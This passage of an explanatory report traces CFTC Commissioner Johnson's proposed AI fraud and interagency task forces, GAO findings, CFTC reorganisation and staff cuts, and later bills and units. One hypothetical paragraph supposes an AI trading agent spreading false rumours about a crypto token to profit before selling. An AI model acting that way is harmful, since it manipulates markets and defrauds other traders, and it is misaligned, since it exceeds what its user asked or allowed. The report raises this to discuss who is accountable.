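A better defence, which Johnson did not make, is that FSOC is concerned with the stability of the financial system, and AI can do a good deal of harm without threatening that. For example, a lending model could wrongly reject thousands of applicants. Her task force could have dealt with such cases, and it would have had a standing duty to advise the AI Safety Institute. Even so, the Treasury secretary could probably have given both jobs to FSOC's working group more quickly than the CFTC could have persuaded seven agencies to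 join a new body. Regulators can also meet without a task force. Johnson (2025), in *Statement Of CFTC Commissioner Johnson*, described a roundtable she had convened in London that July for market and prudential regulators from the United States, the United Kingdom and Europe.

Officials at most of the seven regulators GAO interviewed thought their existing legal powers were generally sufficient to supervise AI. The exception was the NCUA, where GAO found two gaps. The NCUA's guidance on managing model risk dated from 2016 and covered only models of interest-rate risk. The agency also had no authority to examine the technology companies that supply credit unions, which often cannot afford to build AI systems themselves. In 2015, GAO asked Congress to consider granting that authority, but Congress had not done so by February 2025. These findings do not suggest that a lack of meetings was the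 main problem.

An interagency task force might have helped with the first gap, because the other banking regulators already had broader guidance that the NCUA could adapt. It could only have lobbied on the second. GAO recommended that the NCUA update its guidance and repeated its request to Congress, but did not propose a new interagency body. Johnson cited the report in July 2025 for its account of how firms and regulators use AI, but not for its findings on coordination.

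One episode in the report can support either side. In January 2024 the SEC, state securities regulators and the brokerage industry's self-regulator jointly warned investors about frauds that claim to use AI. The CFTC published its own warning about AI scams the same day. The timing suggests that the agencies were talking to each other, but they still issued two separate warnings.

### A task force without prosecutors

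Johnson's list left out the Justice Department, the FBI and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which handles consumer fraud outside banking. It also left out state authorities and the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), the Treasury bureau that collects banks' reports of suspicious transactions. Several of the eight members can bring civil cases, but Johnson never suggested that they do so jointly. Mondaq's *Reviewing 2024 CFTC AI Initiatives and Looking Ahead* nevertheless describes one interagency task force that would oversee markets to prevent the misuse of AI. This description combines the membership of one of her proposals with the purpose of the other.

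Suppose a gang uses deepfake videos to sell shares in a fake currency-trading fund, and the victims pay by bank transfer. Johnson's interagency task force might notice that several banks had missed the same warning signs, and recommend better checks. The CFTC could sue the gang with or without the task force. The government would need the FBI and a federal prosecutor to arrest anyone, and neither would be on the task force.

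President Barack Obama created an earlier interagency task force on fraud, the Financial Fraud Enforcement Task Force, through Executive Order 13519 in November 2009. The attorney general chaired it, and the Justice Department paid for its administration. Its members included the FBI, the FTC, FinCEN, the Secret Service and six of Johnson's eight agencies. The other two were the NCUA, which was not a member, and the CFPB, which did not yet exist. Obama also encouraged the attorney general to invite associations of state and local prosecutors to join the task force's enforcement work.

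This task force advised the attorney general on significant cases, recommended ways for agencies to cooperate, and coordinated operations with state and local police. Obama's order left every agency's legal powers unchanged, so federal prosecutors, not the task force, still brought criminal charges, and the SEC and CFTC still brought civil suits.

President Donald Trump replaced it in July 2018 with a narrower body, under the White House's *Executive Order Regarding the Establishment of the Task Force on Market Integrity*. All its core members came from the Justice Department, including the FBI. The department was to invite officials from other agencies, including all eight on Johnson's list, when it prepared guidance on fraud cases or recommendations to the president. Trump's order explicitly covered cyber-fraud and digital currency fraud, but it dropped the invitation to state prosecutors.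 The headline on the trade news site regreport.info, *Financial institution regulators, others absent from new fraud task force* (2018), is correct about the core membership, but the regulators could still take part by invitation.

Both presidents put the Justice Department in charge, and an interagency AI fraud task force that prosecuted cases would need the same arrangement, because none of Johnson's eight agencies can bring criminal charges. It would also need rules for sharing evidence. Federal law keeps grand jury material secret, and prosecutors often need a judge's permission to give it to a civil agency. Bank supervisors hold confidential examination records that they cannot share freely. Defendants may also object if a civil regulator questions them mainly to help a criminal case. Johnson's task force could avoid most of these problems because it would discuss risks and guidance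 rather than named suspects.

Its legal basis could also be simpler. Eight agencies can agree in writing to share information and draft guidance. A president can direct the Justice Department to lead a criminal task force, as Obama and Trump did, but only Congress could give the CFTC or the SEC the power to prosecute. An executive order is also easy to undo. Trump ended Obama's task force with a single clause less than nine years after it was created.

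### Where coordination was missing

The case for an interagency body is much stronger for fraud than for AI oversight. For GAO's *Consumer Protection* (2025), auditors interviewed officials at 13 federal agencies that work against scams. The agencies cooperated in some ways, including through a consumer complaint database that the FTC runs, but each worked largely on its own. None of the officials knew of a government-wide strategy, and GAO could not find one. The FBI estimated that it received about 589,400 scam complaints in 2023, with losses of $10.55 billion.

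FBI officials also told GAO that they had no formal mechanism to "deconflict" investigations, which means preventing agencies that are pursuing the same suspects from spoiling each other's cases. Investigations of an AI fraud scheme that crosses several markets could easily have this problem. Johnson's eight regulators could not have solved it, because the FBI was not among them. GAO's findings are therefore better evidence for the interagency fraud task force that some readers thought she had proposed than for the task force of eight regulators she did propose.

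Agencies disagreed about how much a common strategy could achieve. FTC officials said that no single agency had the authority to tackle every kind of fraud, and that a strategy could help if it came with significant resources. Treasury officials warned that overlapping mandates would make a fully coordinated strategy hard to carry out. Results abroad are mixed. Australia reported that scam losses fell 13.1 per cent from 2022 to 2023 and credited its new anti-scam centre. In the United Kingdom, which adopted a fraud strategy in May 2023, fraud at first fell year on year but was up 19 per cent by September 2024.

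GAO recommended that the FBI lead work on a national strategy with the CFPB, the FTC and the Treasury. Nearly a year later there was still no strategy. GAO director Seto Bagdoyan (2026) told Congress in his testimony, *Consumer Protection*, that the FBI and FTC had raised concerns about related recommendations, such as a common definition of scams, partly because agencies have different authorities and mandates. The regulators on Johnson's proposed task force would have faced the same difficulty. By June 2026, the FBI had paused its work on the strategy to respond to a new executive order on cybercrime and fraud, according to the status updates that accompany GAO's *Consumer Protection* (2025). GAO replied that a strategy was still needed despite the order.

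## What came of the proposals

Neither task force existed when Johnson left the CFTC in September 2025. By then the agency had merged its specialist enforcement teams, and President Trump had revoked the executive order she cited in support of the interagency body. Other agencies and members of Congress have since set up or proposed bodies that resemble parts of her designs. They did not necessarily take the idea from her, because many people in Washington were worried about deepfakes and scams at the same time.

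### The advisory and the chief AI officer

The CFTC staff advisory of December 2024 was a partial success for Johnson. It drew on comments that firms had sent in response to the agency's request that January, and it warned firms against AI washing. But it only reminded them of duties they already had, and it created no team. Johnson credited the directors of the clearing, data, market oversight and market participants divisions. She did not name the enforcement division as a contributor, which fits the advisory's purpose of helping registered firms comply with the rules. She repeated her call for both task forces the same day, so she did not regard the advisory as a substitute for either.

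Johnson also remarked that the CFTC named its first chief AI officer shortly after her proposal. She had proposed the interagency task force before the appointment, but she first proposed the fraud task force the day after the CFTC announced it. A likelier reason for the timing is that the White House had told federal agencies in March 2024 to name chief AI officers. The job is also quite different from either of her proposals, since a chief AI officer mainly oversees an agency's own use of AI and does not investigate fraud.

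### Nine task forces become two

Caroline Pham became acting chairman of the CFTC on 20 January 2025 and reorganised its enforcement division on 4 February, eleven days after Johnson had argued in Chicago for an AI fraud team. Meister and colleagues list nine task forces that the reorganisation replaced. One was the Cybersecurity and Emerging Technologies task force, created in 2023, which was the closest to Johnson's proposal because its remit mentioned AI.

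According to the CFTC (2025), the Complex Fraud Task Force took over all investigations and lawsuits involving complex fraud and manipulation, for every type of asset. The Retail Fraud and General Enforcement Task Force handled retail fraud and other violations of the Commodity Exchange Act. Pham said the simpler structure would be more efficient and let the agency bring more cases against fraudsters. She also wanted to end "regulation by enforcement", her term for penalising firms under rules that the CFTC had never clearly explained. Meister and colleagues note that she had made the same complaint as a commissioner.

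Pham's use of two general task forces makes it much easier to decide who takes a case that several specialist teams could once have claimed. Pham's stated priority, fraud against ordinary customers, also covers most of the AI scams that Johnson described. But no team was specifically assigned to learn how trading models work, which matters most when an algorithm may have manipulated a market.

One 2025 judgment partly supports the view that the CFTC did not need a specialist team. Paul Weiss describes a default judgment against two foreign nationals who falsely claimed to run an automated trading program, a lie much like the one in the Mirror Trading case. The court ordered them to pay a civil penalty of $96.5 million and give up more than $32 million in gains. However, the CFTC had filed the case in 2022, so it is poor evidence of what the two new task forces could do. The defendants also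 did not contest the case, and the CFTC again did not have to explain a trading system to a judge.

Pham made two other changes that affected Johnson's ideas. In May 2025 she moved the Market Surveillance Branch, which monitors trading for signs of abuse, from the enforcement division to the Division of Market Oversight. Johnson had wanted better surveillance and specialist investigators, and the move put those functions in separate divisions. Under an April 2025 staff advisory, other divisions would refer a supervision failure to enforcement only if it was material, for example because the deficiencies were "especially egregious or prolonged" or managers had knowingly broken the rules.

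That limit matters when a trading program learns to manipulate prices by itself, because poor supervision may be the only violation the CFTC can prove. Under the April advisory, a firm with mediocre controls might only have to fix them, without facing an enforcement case. This is reasonable for an honest mistake, but it gives firms less reason to test a profitable model thoroughly before they use it. Evidence of actual manipulation could still go to the enforcement division.

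From February 2025, the enforcement division offered a discount of up to 55 per cent on penalties for firms that reported their own misconduct and cooperated fully. This is compatible with Johnson's proposal, since the CFTC could fine deliberate AI fraudsters more and still reward firms that come forward. But the discount will do little about the anonymous scammers who worried her most, because they don't intend to report themselves.

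### Fewer staff and fewer cases

The CFTC also lost many of the people who might have staffed a new team. NPR's *As crypto and prediction markets expand, their regulator shrinks* (2026) reports that by the end of 2025 the agency had 21 per cent fewer staff than its average over the previous ten years. It brought nearly 80 per cent fewer enforcement actions in 2025 than its annual average for the previous decade. According to Paul Weiss, it brought 58 new actions in 2024 and secured a record $17.1 billion in monetary relief.

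Some of the decline was deliberate. Pham wanted fewer cases about recordkeeping and other technical failures, so the total was likely to fall. She said that by May 2025 the division had disposed of half its open matters, several hundred in all, and that this freed staff to pursue fraudsters. But that alone cannot explain so large a drop. If the number of fraud cases had held steady, they must have made up less than about a fifth of the agency's earlier work, yet in fiscal year 2023 alone the CFTC brought 44 cases of fraud or manipulation involving digital assets.

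Two former enforcement lawyers gave NPR a harsher account. Jeff Le Rich said the agency had punished people for bringing crypto cases, and that many of those who worked on them left or were forced out. Joe Konizeski, who was forced out himself, said that Pham had ordered staff to close their crypto cases and that the CFTC had also dropped a foreign-exchange fraud case for lack of staff. The staffing and enforcement figures come from government data, though both men may have grievances. Pham did not respond to NPR's request for comment. The CFTC did not directly address Le Rich's claim, and said that some staff had "opted to step away from public service".

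Staffing rose slightly in 2026, and the CFTC told NPR that it was on track to hire about 100 people in "mission critical areas" by the end of the year. It did not say how many would work on enforcement. Senator Elizabeth Warren asked GAO to investigate the staff reductions, and GAO planned to begin in December 2026.

All this makes Johnson's fraud task force less practical, though it may be needed more. She had suggested drawing attorneys and investigators from across the enforcement division. Ten people are much harder to spare now that the division has lost many of its experienced lawyers, and a specialist team would have left even fewer people to handle ordinary fraud. The CFTC would now probably have to hire AI specialists from outside.

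### AI at the CFTC under Michael Selig

Michael Selig succeeded Pham in December 2025 and was still the agency's only commissioner in November 2026. In January 2026 he launched a "Future-Proof" initiative, whose name resembles the titles of two of Johnson's speeches, almost certainly by coincidence. Johnson wanted to prepare the agency for AI with more information, staff and guidance, whereas Selig ordered a review of existing rules and promised "the minimum effective dose of regulation".

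The CFTC's main forum for AI in 2026 was its Innovation Task Force. In September the CFTC (2026) announced that the task force would hold the Frontier Forum Series, public roundtables on new financial technology. Technology developers and public officials would discuss how the agency could promote responsible innovation while protecting people who trade in its markets. The first roundtable, on 28 October, was about AI and "agentic finance", in which AI agents trade or manage money on a person's behalf. *CFTC Innovation Task Force Unveils Agenda for Inaugural Frontier Forum* (2026) called the subject "Super Intelligence".

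The Innovation Task Force has little in common with the fraud task force Johnson proposed. She wanted investigators who could build cases, while its forums are for discussion. The forums are much closer to the series of public roundtables on AI that she also suggested in May 2024. The CFTC's announcement does not mention her, however, and regulators hold roundtables on many subjects, so the overlap is best seen as partial.

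At the October forum, Selig raised a problem that Johnson had worked on for years. EconoTimes' *CFTC Chair Selig Raises Accountability Questions for Crypto-Trading Agents* (2026) reports that he asked how the rules apply to software that trades crypto for its users, and who is accountable for what it does. His example was a refrigerator that stakes Ether, locking up the cryptocurrency to earn a return. Law360's *CFTC's Selig Vows 'Grounded' Oversight Of Agentic Finance* reports that he promised a "grounded" approach that would consider the risks, and asked the industry for its views.

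AI agents make it harder to say who is responsible for fraud than it was in Johnson's examples, which mostly involved a firm running its own trading program. Suppose a customer tells an agent to make as much money as possible, and the agent spreads false rumours about a crypto token before selling it. The customer may not have known, the developer may never have heard of the token, and the trading platform may have seen only ordinary orders. To prove fraud, the CFTC would still have to show that one of them acted intentionally or recklessly. A specialist team could trace what each of them knew, but if none of them knew anything, only a change in the rules would make anyone responsible.

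In October 2026 Selig said that the agency was also building AI to police markets, according to Law360's *CFTC's Selig Says Agency Is Building AI To Police Markets*. Johnson had asked at Davos for better surveillance, so this meets part of her request. Such software could flag a suspicious pattern of cancelled orders among millions of trades, but someone would still have to find out who was behind the orders and prove what they intended. Johnson had wanted her team to do that work.

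### The interagency task force loses its basis

The change of administration hurt Johnson's other proposal, the interagency task force. On 20 January 2025, the day she recommended it at Davos, Trump revoked Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. The eight regulators could still work together by agreement, but Johnson could no longer present the task force as a way to carry out the president's policy, and the new president wanted fewer restrictions on AI.

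The task force was to advise the AI Safety Institute, which the Commerce Department renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025. The department also gave more emphasis to national security and American competitiveness. The center would still test AI systems, but with a focus on dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, which left bank chatbots and trading models even further from its main work than before.

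Regulators continued some cooperation on AI without Johnson's task force. In December 2025 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced an AI working group at FSOC, whose members already included all eight regulators on Johnson's list. The group would look for ways AI could make the financial system more resilient, and watch for risks. GAO had reported in May that FSOC had a working group on AI, so this may have been a relaunch. The group did much of what Johnson wanted from the interagency body, but with the Treasury in charge instead of the CFTC.

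The CFTC and SEC also began to align their rules in 2025. Pham called the effort "a new beginning for coordination" and the end of a "turf war", according to Paul Weiss. Johnson had asked for this kind of harmonisation, but the effort covered two agencies instead of eight and mainly concerned crypto. It suggests that regulators cooperate more easily when their leaders share a goal and have particular rules to write, neither of which Johnson could supply for AI.

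Johnson convened a roundtable in London in July 2025, which was the closest she came to convening an interagency body herself. The mix of regulators was close to what she had proposed, but also included British and European ones. She could only invite people to a meeting, whereas a task force would have had a fixed membership and a continuing duty to produce guidance. She left the CFTC less than two months after the roundtable.

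### Similar units and bills elsewhere

The closest match to Johnson's proposed fraud task force is the SEC's Cyber and Emerging Technologies Unit, created in February 2025, the same month that Pham merged the CFTC's teams. The SEC staffed it with about 30 fraud specialists and attorneys from several offices. Its first listed priority was fraud committed with emerging technologies such as AI, and it also covered hacking, crypto fraud and the takeover of customers' brokerage accounts. The unit replaced an existing one for crypto and cyber cases, so the SEC gave an existing team a wider remit, roughly as the CFTC could have done with its 2023 task force. The unit can bring only civil cases, and only where securities law applies.

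The Justice Department took a different approach in November 2025, when it announced a Scam Center Strike Force. Its prosecutors work with the FBI and the Secret Service against criminal compounds in Southeast Asia that defraud Americans, mostly through fake crypto investments. The strike force has powers that both of Johnson's proposed task forces lacked, including the power to bring criminal charges and seize stolen money. It targets a type of criminal organisation rather than a technology, which is probably the better choice for these scams because the same gang may use a deepfake on one victim and ordinary text messages on the next.

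In Congress, the Preventing Deep Fake Scams Act comes closest to the merged "AI fraud task force" described in news reports. Representatives Brittany Pettersen, a Democrat, and Mike Flood, a Republican, introduced it in the House in February 2025. As introduced, the bill called for a task force on AI in financial services, led by the Treasury and made up mainly of banking regulators. It would study how banks can use AI against fraud and how criminals use it against customers, then report to Congress within a year. Like Johnson's proposed interagency body, the task force would have no power to investigate or prosecute, but it would have a deadline and a legal mandate, which she had been unable to offer.

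Another bill, the AI Fraud Deterrence Act, resembles Johnson's call for heavier penalties. Introduced by Representatives Ted Lieu and Neal Dunn in November 2025, it would raise the maximum criminal penalties for mail, wire and bank fraud committed with the help of AI. Johnson proposed higher civil fines, which the CFTC could impose through its own policy. The bill has the same weakness as her proposal, since longer sentences do little to deter people who do not expect to be caught.

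### Johnson's nomination to the SEC

Johnson may soon return to government. On 12 November 2026 Trump nominated her to a Democratic seat on the SEC, for a term that would end in June 2029 (Almazora, 2026, *Trump nominates Johnson, Levine to fill SEC's empty commission seats*). The same day he nominated Matthew Rowland, a former member of her staff, and Nathan Anonick, a Republican Senate lawyer, to the CFTC. If the Senate confirmed both men, Selig would have colleagues who could argue for a task force, though Rowland's past work for Johnson is no evidence that he would revive hers.

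The main subject of Johnson's confirmation hearing on 19 November was tokenized stocks, which are blockchain-based versions of ordinary shares. She supported having the SEC write formal rules for them after public comment rather than rely only on exemptions, according to Basis Desk's *SEC Nominees Back Rulemaking for Tokenized Stocks* (2026). Senators also asked the nominees about AI. The Senate Banking Committee voted 24 to 0 on 1 December to send her nomination to the full Senate, according to EconoTimes' *Senate Banking Committee Advances Johnson, Levine to Full Senate Vote* (2026). If the Senate does not vote before the new Congress meets in January, the White House will generally have to resubmit the nomination.

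If the Senate confirms her, Johnson will join an agency that has already set up something close to the fraud task force she proposed. The agency is another of the eight proposed members of her interagency task force, so she could also argue for that body from inside it. But she would again be a single commissioner, under a chairman from the other party who directs the staff.
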